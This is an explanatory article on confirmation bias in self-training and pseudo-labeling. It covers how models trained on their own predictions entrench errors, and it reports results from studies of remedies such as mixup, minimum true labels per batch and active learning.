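# Confirmation bias in self-training and pseudo-labeling

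## What are self-training, pseudo-labels and confirmation bias?

Self-training is a machine-learning method in which a model learns from its own predictions, or those of an earlier or parallel copy, as if they were the true answers. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. People use self-training when they have plenty of data but few labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on a wrong one can make the model more confident in the same mistake. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias, a term borrowed from psychology.

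### Classifiers, confidence and loss

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing image recognition, consists of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as cats and airplanes. Every photograph has a correct label, so researchers can hide most of the labels and measure how well a method does without them. In one setup in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues trained on 45,000 of these photographs and kept the labels of only 500.

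A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier typically outputs a probability for every class. For one photograph, it might give 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and a total of 0.1 to the other eight classes. Its prediction is then "cat", and its confidence is 0.7.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 photographs that it classifies with 80% confidence, it should get about 80 right. If it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident, and using those predictions as labels introduces 40 errors instead of the expected 20.

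Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss. When the label is a single class, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that class. If the label is "cat", the loss is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1, 0.36 at 0.7, and 0.01 at 0.99. Because some loss remains even when the prediction agrees with the label, training keeps pushing the probability toward 1, whether or not the label is correct.

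Semi-supervised learning uses labeled and unlabeled examples together. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives 1 to 10% as a typical labeled share, and 500 photographs out of 45,000 is near the bottom of that range. The other 44,500 help only if the way the inputs cluster is related to the classes. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) uses handwritten digits as an example. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write, so a large set of unlabeled digits has a gap between the two classes where it is sensible to put the boundary. *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (Zhu, 2007) describes the opposite case, in which two classes overlap heavily, the right boundary runs through the densest region, and methods that look for a gap perform badly. Zhu adds that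 such a mismatch is hard to detect in advance.

### The self-training loop

Applied to the 45,000 photographs, the basic procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the 500 labeled photographs.
2. Run it on the unlabeled ones.
3. Keep some of its predictions, usually the most confident, and add those photographs to the training set with the predictions as their labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and return to step 2.

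In the version that Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, set out, the loop ends when no unlabeled examples remain or when no remaining prediction qualifies. At each round the new classifier minimizes

average loss on true labels + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + a penalty on complexity,

where γ is a number that the researcher sets to control how much the pseudo-labels count. This balance matters a lot. If someone instead adds up the loss over all 45,000 photographs, as in the basic loss of Arazo and colleagues, each photograph counts equally and the pseudo-labeled ones outnumber the truly labeled ones by 89 to 1.

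Self-training keeps only some of the predictions because, according to Amini and colleagues, if the first classifier labeled everything at once, the retrained classifier would perform just like the first. The argument is clearest for a loss that only counts mistakes. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* points out that the unlabeled data then have no effect, since a classifier makes no mistakes against labels it has just produced. The argument is weaker for cross-entropy, because a prediction with probability 0.7 still has a loss against its own label, and training on that label makes the model more confident.

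The strength of that push depends on the form of the pseudo-label. A hard pseudo-label is a single class, so the photograph above is labeled "cat" and the 0.2 for "dog" is discarded. A soft pseudo-label keeps all the probabilities, so the training target remains 0.7 cat and 0.2 dog. Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. Arazo and colleagues chose soft labels because they got better results with them. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), which trains with hard labels partly to save computation, reports no significant difference between the two in its smaller experiments.

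The model that produces the pseudo-labels is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. They can be separate networks. For instance, an engineer might train one network on the 500 labeled photographs, freeze it, use it to label the rest, and train a second network on the result. *Meta Pseudo Labels* describes ordinary pseudo-labeling this way, with a fixed teacher. One network can also be both teacher and student, producing new labels for itself as it learns.

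### Scudder, Yarowsky and Lee

*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* calls self-training probably the earliest idea for using unlabeled data in classification, and traces it to a handful of papers from 1965 to 1970. The first of these, Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965), analyzed a machine that had to detect a fixed but unknown pattern occurring at random times. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector for that pattern. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and derived the error rate that this version approaches in the long run. It never matches the best detector, but "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

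Thirty years later, in 1995, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied the loop to language. The task was to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, such as "plant" the organism or "plant" the factory. Yarowsky had 7,538 unlabeled occurrences of "plant" and started with two seed words. He labeled the 82 occurrences near "life" as organisms and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% undecided. The algorithm then built a ranked list of clues (nearby words that reliably went with one sense) and classified each new occurrence by the strongest clue present. It added classifications above a probability threshold to the training set, rebuilt the list, and repeated the process until the undecided set stopped shrinking. By the end, better clues, such as "growth" right after "plant" or "car" somewhere nearby, had replaced the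 seed words at the top of the list.

Across twelve words, the best version of Yarowsky's method averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labeled examples. That version took its seeds from dictionary definitions and also used the rule that a word rarely changes sense within one document. Accuracy depended on the choice of seeds. With just two seed words per target and no document rule, average accuracy was 90.6%, and for "sake" (benefit or Japanese drink) it was 59.6%, well below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense. With dictionary seeds, accuracy for "sake" was 95.8%. Yarowsky's explanation for the low score is that a single word cannot represent a sense with a wide range of uses.

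Yarowsky's algorithm was also designed to correct its own mistakes. An example stayed in the training set only while its probability remained above the threshold, and if later evidence discredited the clue used to label it, the example became undecided again. Yarowsky reports that this usually fixed early misclassifications, but warns that some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To dislodge them, the algorithm widened the window of text it examined and randomly shifted the threshold.

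Lee (2013) did much to popularize the word "pseudo-label" in *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits with the first use of the technique in deep learning for images. Lee's method is simpler than Yarowsky's. A single network trains on labeled and unlabeled images at the same time. After every update to its parameters, the network classifies the unlabeled images again and uses the most probable class as the label, with no threshold and no separate rounds. Instead of selecting pseudo-labels, Lee controls their weight in the loss, which is zero at the start of training, while predictions are poor, and later rises gradually to 3. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs training even on the labeled data, while too low a weight wastes the unlabeled data.

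Lee tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 to 3,000 labeled examples. The figures below are error rates on test digits for the same network with and without pseudo-labels.

| Labeled digits | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% |
| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% |
| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% |

The gains are well outside the margins of error that Lee gives. However, Lee tuned some of the method's settings on a separate set of 1,000 labeled digits. In the 100-label case, that is ten times as many true labels as the network trained on, so someone with only 100 labels couldn't have tuned the settings this way.

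Lee also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. With 600 labels, pseudo-labeling cut the entropy of the network's predictions on unlabeled digits to about a fifth of its earlier value. Lee takes this as a sign that the classes had separated more cleanly, and the lower error rate supports that reading here. The drop in entropy isn't enough to show this by itself, because entropy would also fall if the network became more certain of wrong answers.

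### Where the term "confirmation bias" comes from

Researchers noticed this danger well before it had a settled name. Yarowsky described entrenched clues, and Zhu noted in a survey that a classification mistake "can reinforce itself" and that some algorithms drop a pseudo-label when confidence in it falls.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, applied the psychological term "confirmation bias" to a problem in consistency regularization, which trains a model to give the same prediction for altered versions of one input, such as an image with and without added noise. One prediction serves as the target for the other, so the model is both teacher and student, and the targets may well be wrong. The loss combines a penalty for misclassifying labeled images with a penalty for missing these self-made targets. Confirmation bias occurs when the second penalty has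 so much weight that it outweighs the first and keeps the model from learning anything new. Tarvainen and Valpola's remedy was to improve the targets by using a better teacher, whose weights are an average of the student's past weights.

Arazo and colleagues, who cite that work, define confirmation bias more narrowly as "overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels predicted by the network". Overfitting here means that the network fits the wrong labels themselves instead of the pattern that the correct ones share. Much like Tarvainen and Valpola, they say that the model becomes more confident in its incorrect predictions and tends to resist further change. They also mention an older name, noise accumulation.

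Tarvainen and Valpola's account is about the balance between two loss terms, while Arazo and colleagues' is about what the network ends up fitting, which can go wrong even if the true labels keep plenty of weight. A large network could classify all 500 labeled photographs correctly and still memorize thousands of wrong pseudo-labels on the others. In both accounts, the model grows more confident in its own wrong predictions because it trains on them. Confirmation bias is this growth in confidence, not the initial error in the pseudo-label. For example, a network might give a photograph of a dog a 0.6 probability of being a cat, then 0.95 after training on that label.

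In psychology, confirmation bias has a rather different meaning. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what a person already believes or expects. A classic experiment gives people the numbers 2-4-6 and asks them to find the rule by proposing further triplets. Someone who suspects "successive even numbers" tends to propose only successive even numbers, is told that each triplet fits, and never discovers that the rule might be any three increasing numbers.

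Confirmation bias in people differs from confirmation bias in self-training most clearly in where the evidence comes from. People in the 2-4-6 experiment choose poor tests, but the experimenter's answers could in principle prove them wrong. A pseudo-label is the model's own output, so it provides no outside evidence. A person may also want to be right, while a classifier has no such motive, but this can't be the whole difference because Nickerson counts the bias as equally well documented in people with no stake in the answer. Keeping only confident predictions somewhat resembles a preference for agreeable evidence, but a programmer wrote that rule, and the problem does not depend on it, since Lee's method keeps every prediction and can still train on its own mistakes.

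People who learn categories without feedback may be a closer human parallel. *When unsupervised training benefits category learning* compares them to self-training algorithms, which learn from their own responses when nobody supplies the correct ones. It hypothesizes that such practice improves performance only if the learner's internal picture of the categories already fits the task reasonably well. Otherwise, most of the learner's guesses are wrong, and repeating them strengthens false beliefs.

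## Why does training on its own predictions entrench a model's mistakes?

The effect already appears in a logistic model, the simplest kind of classifier, which chooses between two classes such as cat and dog. It computes a score s for each photograph and converts it into a probability p that the photograph shows a cat:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores bring p closer to 1. Each training step moves the score against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the score changes. For cross-entropy loss and a target t (1 for cat, 0 for dog, or something in between), the gradient is p − t. The score therefore changes by

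learning rate × (t − p),

where the learning rate is a number that the researcher sets to control the size of the steps.

Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the model gives "cat" a probability p of 0.60. With a soft pseudo-label, the target is also 0.60, so the gradient is p − p = 0 and the model doesn't change. With a hard pseudo-label, the target is 1, and the score for "cat" rises by the learning rate times (1 − p). At a learning rate of 1, the probability of "cat" goes from 0.60 to about 0.69, then 0.75, then 0.80. After ten steps it is 0.91, and it keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

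A single step with the true label would have lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, which is enough to correct the prediction. Even after three steps in the wrong direction, two steps with the true label would correct it, because a true label produces a larger update when the model is more confident in its mistake. The mistake lasts in this small model because training never includes a true label for that photograph, not because the mistake is especially hard to undo.

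### When self-training is neutral

A programmer can also draw the pseudo-label at random, using the model's probabilities. In the example, the draw is "cat" 60% of the time, which raises the score by 0.4, and "dog" 40% of the time, which lowers it by 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

The same holds for any model that assigns probabilities to its outputs. Write y for a possible output and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since p(y) ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y), the average gradient over the model's own samples is

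Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this identity to argue that growing confidence is not inherent to self-training. Several things upset the balance, though:

- Taking the top class. The 40% of draws that would have been "dog" never happen, so every step raises the score.
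- Filtering by confidence. If the programmer draws labels at random but keeps only those with a probability above 0.5, the "dog" draws disappear again.
- Truncated sampling. Language models often choose each next word from a list that leaves out the least likely options. Those options then never get the upward pushes that would offset the downward ones.
- Repeated passes. After one step, the drawn label is no longer a sample from the current model. In the example, one pass leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.69 or 0.45, depending on the draw, and a second pass over the same label moves it to 0.75 or 0.34. The model is now surer of whichever class came up than it was of either class at the start.
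- Finite samples. The average is zero over many draws, but any real batch departs from it. These departures have no systematic direction, but nothing pulls the model back afterward, because the next labels come from the changed model.

Sumit and colleagues found that truncation and repetition accounted for the growing confidence of a small language model trained on its own answers.

Neutral training, with exact samples or fixed soft labels, doesn't correct mistakes either. A wrong prediction at 0.60 stays at 0.60 on average unless labels on other photographs move it. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels and still saw confirmation bias, probably in part because they also added a loss term that penalizes spread-out predictions. They added it because they were concerned that soft labels alone would give the network too little guidance.

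### Hard labels and entropy

That extra term comes from entropy minimization, a method that Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) introduced in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Training maximizes

log-likelihood of the true labels − λ × entropy of the predictions on unlabeled data,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Without that term, unlabeled data have no effect on a classifier of this kind. An unlabeled photograph is compatible with every class, the class probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The entropy term adds an assumption, namely that the classes overlap little and the model should therefore be sure of its answers.

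Grandvalet and Bengio show that a standard form of self-training is the special case λ = 1. They recommend smaller values to limit the influence of the unlabeled data. In their simulations with two well-defined clusters, entropy minimization had an average error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without unlabeled data and 10.4% with every label known. They then drew the true class boundary through the middle of each cluster, violating the assumption that each cluster belongs to one class. Entropy minimization still did almost no harm, because they chose λ by checking predictions against true labels, which led to values near zero. Self-training with λ fixed at 1 can't reduce the influence of the unlabeled data in this way.

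Lee describes pseudo-labeling as "in effect equivalent" to this method. Both reduce entropy, but their updates are strongest at different levels of confidence. Grandvalet and Bengio use Shannon entropy, which counts the probabilities of all the classes. Training on a hard pseudo-label instead minimizes −log of the highest probability, called min-entropy. For the two-class model, the table compares how much one step of each method raises the favored class's score at a learning rate of 1.

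| Probability of favored class | Hard pseudo-label | Shannon entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Hard labels change the model most when it is close to guessing, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) warns that early errors of this kind may be unrecoverable. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument and tests for the effect in three popular semi-supervised methods. All three were more accurate but worse calibrated than a network trained only on the labeled images. In one test on a ten-class image dataset, the highest scores for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5. Self-training can therefore correct some mistakes while making a network much more confident in the ones that remain.

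### Self-made errors and random errors

Researchers who study mislabeled data often create it by changing labels at random, and neural networks still learn fairly well from it. Mistakes in pseudo-labels differ because similar inputs tend to share them. Suppose a dataset has many photographs of dogs sleeping curled up. If 35% get a random wrong label, 65% are still labeled "dog", and with ten classes each wrong class gets only about 4%, so the correct label is by far the most common. But if the labels come from a network that mistakes curled-up dogs for cats, nearly all the photographs are labeled "cat", and there is no correct majority to learn from. The wrong labels are also easy to fit because they follow from visual features the network already uses.

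Kamabattula, Musini and colleagues (2021) isolated this difference in *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on correctly labeled photographs and saved its predictions when a chosen share of them were wrong. These predictions became one set of labels. The second set had the same number of each kind of mistake, such as cats labeled "dog", but on randomly chosen photographs. They then trained new networks on each set. The table gives the new networks' highest accuracy during training and their accuracy at the end, both on correctly labeled test photographs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

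| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Random errors, best / final | Self-made errors, best / final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 84.4% / 76.8% | 78.9% / 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 70.1% / 56.7% | 52.5% / 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 57.6% / 52.1% | 58.7% / 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 43.4% / 36.3% | 45.2% / 44.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, the new network reached 70.1% accuracy when the errors were random. When the errors came from the first network, it was barely more accurate than its labels. It had mostly learned to copy the first network, mistakes included. With 20% of the labels wrong, the new network at its most accurate point reproduced 78% of the first network's wrong labels but only 12% of the random ones.

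The gap in best accuracy didn't appear on CIFAR-100, where self-made errors did less damage than random ones by the end of training. Kamabattula and colleagues suggest that generalizing is harder with more classes. Their setup also differs from real self-training, because the network that made the labels had trained on the true labels of the same photographs. So the experiment shows that self-made errors can be much worse than random ones, but not that they always are.

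More data helps against random label errors but may not help against systematic ones. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (Algan and Ulusoy, 2020) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with 35% of the labels wrong. The errors were either spread evenly or made by giving ambiguous items the label of a similar class, according to another network. Using all of the data instead of 10% raised test accuracy from 82% to 89% with evenly spread errors, but accuracy went from 77% to 76% with the similarity-based errors.

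The similarity-based errors were also hard to notice. On held-out pictures with the same kind of label errors as in training, the network trained on similarity-based errors matched 83% of the labels, compared with 58% for the network trained on evenly spread errors. On correct labels, it matched 76%, compared with 89%. Choosing the network that best matched the available labels would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one.

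*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines when errors matter in reinforcement learning, using a language model that answers mathematics problems and is trained to make rewarded answers more likely. Each update combines the gradients from a batch of problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the cat-and-dog example, by contrast, the wrong label acts directly on its own photograph. In a large network, a wrong label matters mainly if many other wrong labels push the shared weights in the same direction.

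If errors are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size. Wilson and colleagues prove that flipping each reward with probability ε, below one half, multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.3, the average update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. In their measurements, randomly flipping up to 30% of rewards preserved the direction, but flipping the same share by selecting the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers did not.

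They also found that a model's own errors need not be systematic in this sense. When the pseudo-label was the majority vote (the most frequent of several sampled answers to one problem), the errors were about as scattered as random rewards would be. Self-generated labels are therefore a warning sign, but the harm depends on whether their errors share a direction.

In reinforcement learning, a model's own mistakes are also more harmful as labels than arbitrary wrong answers are. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong label has no direct effect if the model never produces that answer, because every sampled answer then gets the same reward. Such a label wastes data, but if the model does produce the wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. A pseudo-label taken from the model's own samples is always an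 answer the model can produce, so if it is wrong, training can reinforce it.

### How pseudo-labels outweigh true labels

True labels could stop a shared mistake from growing, but they may have very little weight. Arazo and colleagues show this by splitting the total loss into two parts:

total loss = N_l × average loss on true labels + N_u × average loss on pseudo-labels,

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples. This is where the 89-to-1 imbalance comes from when only 500 of the 45,000 photographs keep their true labels.

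Networks train on small batches, and a batch of 100 of these photographs contains about one true label on average. If the batches are random, roughly a third of them contain none. The few true labels also have less effect once the network has fitted them. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the push from that label is only 0.01, by the formula for the two-class model. The problem is worst early in training, when the pseudo-labels are least accurate.

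The imbalance can be avoided. Lee's loss averages the labeled and unlabeled parts separately, so the limit of 3 on the weight of the pseudo-labels holds however many there are.

Errors can build up even when the number of correct pseudo-labels is rising. In *Combating Confirmation Bias*, Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023) counted both in the task of matching entries for the same person, place or thing across a Chinese and an English database. At each round, a simple self-training method accepted every pair that the model placed close enough together. The number of correct matches grew as the model improved, but so did the number of wrong ones, and these went into the next round of training.

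### Drift toward favored classes

Some classes receive too many pseudo-labels from the start. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found this even when every class had the same number of photographs. They examined FixMatch, which uses confident predictions on lightly altered images as labels for heavily altered versions. On CIFAR-10 with four true labels per class, its pseudo-labels were strongly imbalanced, and it often labeled ships as planes. They found the same problem in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 ImageNet photographs to one class, about three times the true number. They attribute much of the imbalance to similarity between classes, since the classes that received the fewest predictions usually looked much like other classes.

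Hard labels then exaggerate the lead. For example, with photographs of 50 planes and 50 ships, a model might give "plane" a probability of 0.6 for all the planes and 20 of the ships, and 0.4 for the other 30 ships. The average probability of "plane" is 0.54, but 70% of the hard labels are "plane". If training changes only an offset added to every photograph's score, the first step at a learning rate of 1 raises that offset by the difference, 0.16, and so raises the probability of "plane" for every photograph. After four steps, the remaining 30 ships have crossed 0.5 and are labelled "plane" too. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 50%, and every later step makes the model more certain that all the photographs show planes.

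A real network can adjust each class in many other ways, so it doesn't have to collapse like this. But giving every photograph the same class with full confidence brings the pseudo-label part of the loss to zero. For this reason, Arazo and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the average predictions move away from equal class sizes. Wang and colleagues instead keep a running average of the probability given to each class and lower the scores of the favored classes. Both corrections act on the class totals, so they don't fix errors that cancel out in those totals, such as equal numbers of ships labeled "plane" and planes labeled "ship". Other methods give each class its own confidence threshold. Raising a single threshold for all classes can make the imbalance worse, as Wang and colleagues found with CLIP.

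Language models can drift in the same way toward a favored answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote on mathematics problems. By the end of training, it answered "1" to nearly every problem, although "1" was correct only about 2.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. Wilson and colleagues had found that the same base model's majority-vote errors were scattered before training. The training setups may differ, but together the results suggest that scattered errors can converge as the model learns from them.

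## How large is the effect, and how much do mixup and true labels reduce it?

With 500 true labels on CIFAR-10, a network that learned from its own predictions misclassified 52.44% of held-out photographs. Arazo and colleagues reduced this to 13.68% by training the network on blends of photographs (mixup) and putting at least 16 true labels in every batch. Much of the improvement probably comes from less confirmation bias, but not all of it, because mixup also helps networks that train only on true labels.

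### The baseline

The 13-layer network first trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on the labeled photographs alone, then for about 400 epochs on all 45,000 photographs. During each epoch, the program stored the probabilities that the network gave to each unlabeled photograph. At the end of the epoch, these became the photograph's new soft pseudo-label.

The loss included the two penalties described earlier, one on unequal class totals and one on spread-out predictions:

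loss = cross-entropy + 0.8 × R_A + 0.4 × R_H.

R_H is the average entropy of the predictions. R_A compares h_c, the average probability of class c, with an equal share for each of the C classes:

R_A = Σ (1/C) log((1/C) / h_c).

With ten classes, R_A is zero when the average predicted probability of every class is 0.1, and it grows as one class takes over. The weights on R_A and R_H need to be balanced, because R_H can otherwise push the network toward a single class. With R_A weighted at only 0.1 and R_H at 2, the error with 500 labels was 83.96%, not much better than guessing, even with both remedies. R_A also assumes that the classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10, but people with mostly unlabeled data often can't check this.

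Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was of its wrong predictions. In each epoch t, they took all the misclassified photographs and calculated

r_t = average of −(1/C) Σ log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c for one photograph. A prediction that gives all ten classes 0.1 scores 2.30. One that gives 0.91 to a single class and 0.01 to each of the others scores 4.15. In the baseline, r_t rose sharply during training. An average like this can also rise because the network corrects its less certain mistakes and leaves the others, but that is unlikely to explain much here, since over half of the predictions were still wrong.

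### Mixup

The blending method comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*. It combines two training examples, p and q, into a new one:

x = δ x_p + (1 − δ) x_q

y = δ y_p + (1 − δ) y_q

Here x is the image, y is the label, and δ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1, which Arazo and colleagues used, all values of δ are equally likely, while a larger α makes nearly even blends more common.

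Suppose δ is 0.7, the first photograph has a soft pseudo-label of 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog, and the second has the true label "truck". A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 50 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. The new label is 0.56 cat, 0.14 dog and 0.30 truck.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches the label. For this blend, a matching output has a loss of 0.96, while an output of 0.98 cat, 0.01 dog and 0.01 truck has a loss of 2.04. Training therefore penalizes near-certainty on blended images, and the network tends to be less certain on ordinary ones too. A wrong label is also harder to memorize, because its photograph is repeatedly blended with different photographs in different proportions. The network has to process the original photographs separately to make the next pseudo-labels.

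The original tests of mixup used random label errors. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, an ordinary network's predictions matched over 99% of the corrupted labels by the end of training, and its test error was 44.6%. With strong mixup (α = 32), those figures fell to about 14% and 12.7%. However, random errors are often easier to handle than the errors a model makes in its own pseudo-labels.

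### A minimum number of true labels

Arazo and colleagues also set a minimum of k true labels per batch of 100 photographs. With 500 labels and k = 16, the ratio of pseudo-labels to true labels falls from 89 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and each labeled photograph appears about 17 times for every pass through the unlabeled ones. Giving the true labels more weight in the loss would also have restored the balance, but they preferred frequent updates from true labels to occasional large ones.

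The table gives error rates on 5,000 held-out photographs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| k = 16 | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Mixup and k = 16 | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, adding only mixup or only true labels still left about a third of the images misclassified. Adding both cut the error by 38.8 percentage points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was much lower to begin with, and mixup accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

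Adding the minimum to mixup lowered r_t only slightly, yet it cut the error from 32.10% to 13.68%. So lower certainty can't be the whole explanation, and the network also needs regular training on correct labels. But repeating the labeled photographs more often doesn't always help. With mixup and 500 labels, raising k from 8 to 64 increased the error from 13.14% to 19.40%, perhaps because the network then trained on too few unlabeled photographs and overfitted the labeled ones.

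With 500 labels, the baseline may have been worse than no self-training, since a network trained only on the true labels had a test error of 43.64%. The comparison isn't exact, because that network also had extra regularization and was scored on different photographs. With 4,000 labels, the labels-only error was 19.26%, so even the baseline seems to have helped. Mixup also lowered the labels-only error with 500 labels, from 43.64% to 37.60%, so roughly 6 of the 20 points that it gained in self-training could be a general benefit.

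The remedies worked less well on a Wide ResNet, another standard image network with about half as many parameters. With 500 labels, mixup and k = 16, its error was 29.50%. According to Arazo and colleagues, it failed to learn the labeled photographs properly while fitting wrong pseudo-labels. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Dropout at a rate of 10% reduced the error to 14.14%, and adding random color changes to the photographs reduced it further to 10.94%. Dropout at a rate of 30% didn't help, leaving the error at 30.56%. On a third, larger network, the combination of 10% dropout and color changes raised the error slightly, from 13.90% to 14.96%.

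The right settings therefore depend on the network. Arazo and colleagues, like Lee, compared settings using far more true labels (5,000) than the network trained on.

### Early errors

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied when during training the damage happens. They trained a network with FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with a separate confidence threshold for each class, on a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After roughly the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes.

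They then gave the network extra pseudo-labels, made by clustering the points, for five epochs at a time. Averaged over 20 runs, this helped most at the start of training. Wen and colleagues infer that early wrong labels do the most damage. This is plausible and fits Lee's decision to give pseudo-labels no weight at first. But the experiment improved the labels at different times instead of corrupting them. The cluster labels also had their biggest advantage over the network's own predictions at the start, which could account for some of the difference.

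On CIFAR-10 with just 10 true labels, using pseudo-labels from clustering early in training raised accuracy from 58.17% to 68.01%. This gain is weak evidence by itself because the standard deviations over three runs were 13 and 16 points. Keeping the clustering labels until the end of training hurt accuracy, because the network's own predictions eventually became better than those labels. With 40 true labels, FlexMatch was already nearly as accurate as a fully supervised network, so the clustering labels could add little.

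### Unlabeled data from the wrong classes

In all of these experiments, the unlabeled examples belonged to the same classes as the labeled ones. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested what happens when they don't. They trained a network to recognize the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each. The unlabeled photographs came from four classes, and they varied how many of the four were animals. Any pseudo-label for a photograph of a truck is wrong, because the network can only predict animal classes.

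With enough mismatch between the labeled and unlabeled data, using the unlabeled photographs was worse than ignoring them. Oliver and colleagues didn't retune the methods for this test, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. On matching data, they had given every method 1,000 tuning trials, and pseudo-labeling helped. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its error was 17.78%, compared with 20.26% for training on the labeled data alone.

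### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning, which means choosing carefully which examples to label, can also help counter confirmation bias. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) tested it in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, using three altered versions of the MNIST digits. In one, half the classes had only about a tenth of their usual examples. Another consisted mostly of ambiguous digits. In the third, near-copies of one style of writing dominated each class.

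They compared random choice with several strategies. Coverage sampling, which was often the best, picks examples that differ as much as possible from those already labeled. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs with 250 labels.

| Dataset | Labels only, random | FixMatch, random | Labels only, coverage | FixMatch, coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal classes | 68.9% | 69.0% | 79.2% | 90.3% |
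| Ambiguous digits | 82.3% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Unequal styles | 67.8% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 92.9% |

On the ambiguous digits, FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone under either strategy. With up to 200 randomly chosen labels, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed its confidence threshold were wrong. Labeling the examples the network was least sure of instead lowered FixMatch's accuracy to 62.1%, probably because many of those digits had no clear answer. On the unequal classes, the same strategy worked about as well as coverage sampling.

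When some styles were more common than others, FixMatch was less accurate than on ordinary MNIST, even though a larger share of its accepted pseudo-labels was correct. It kept training on the common style and learned little about the rare ones. Self-training can thus reinforce a bias toward the common examples of a class even when most of the labels are right.

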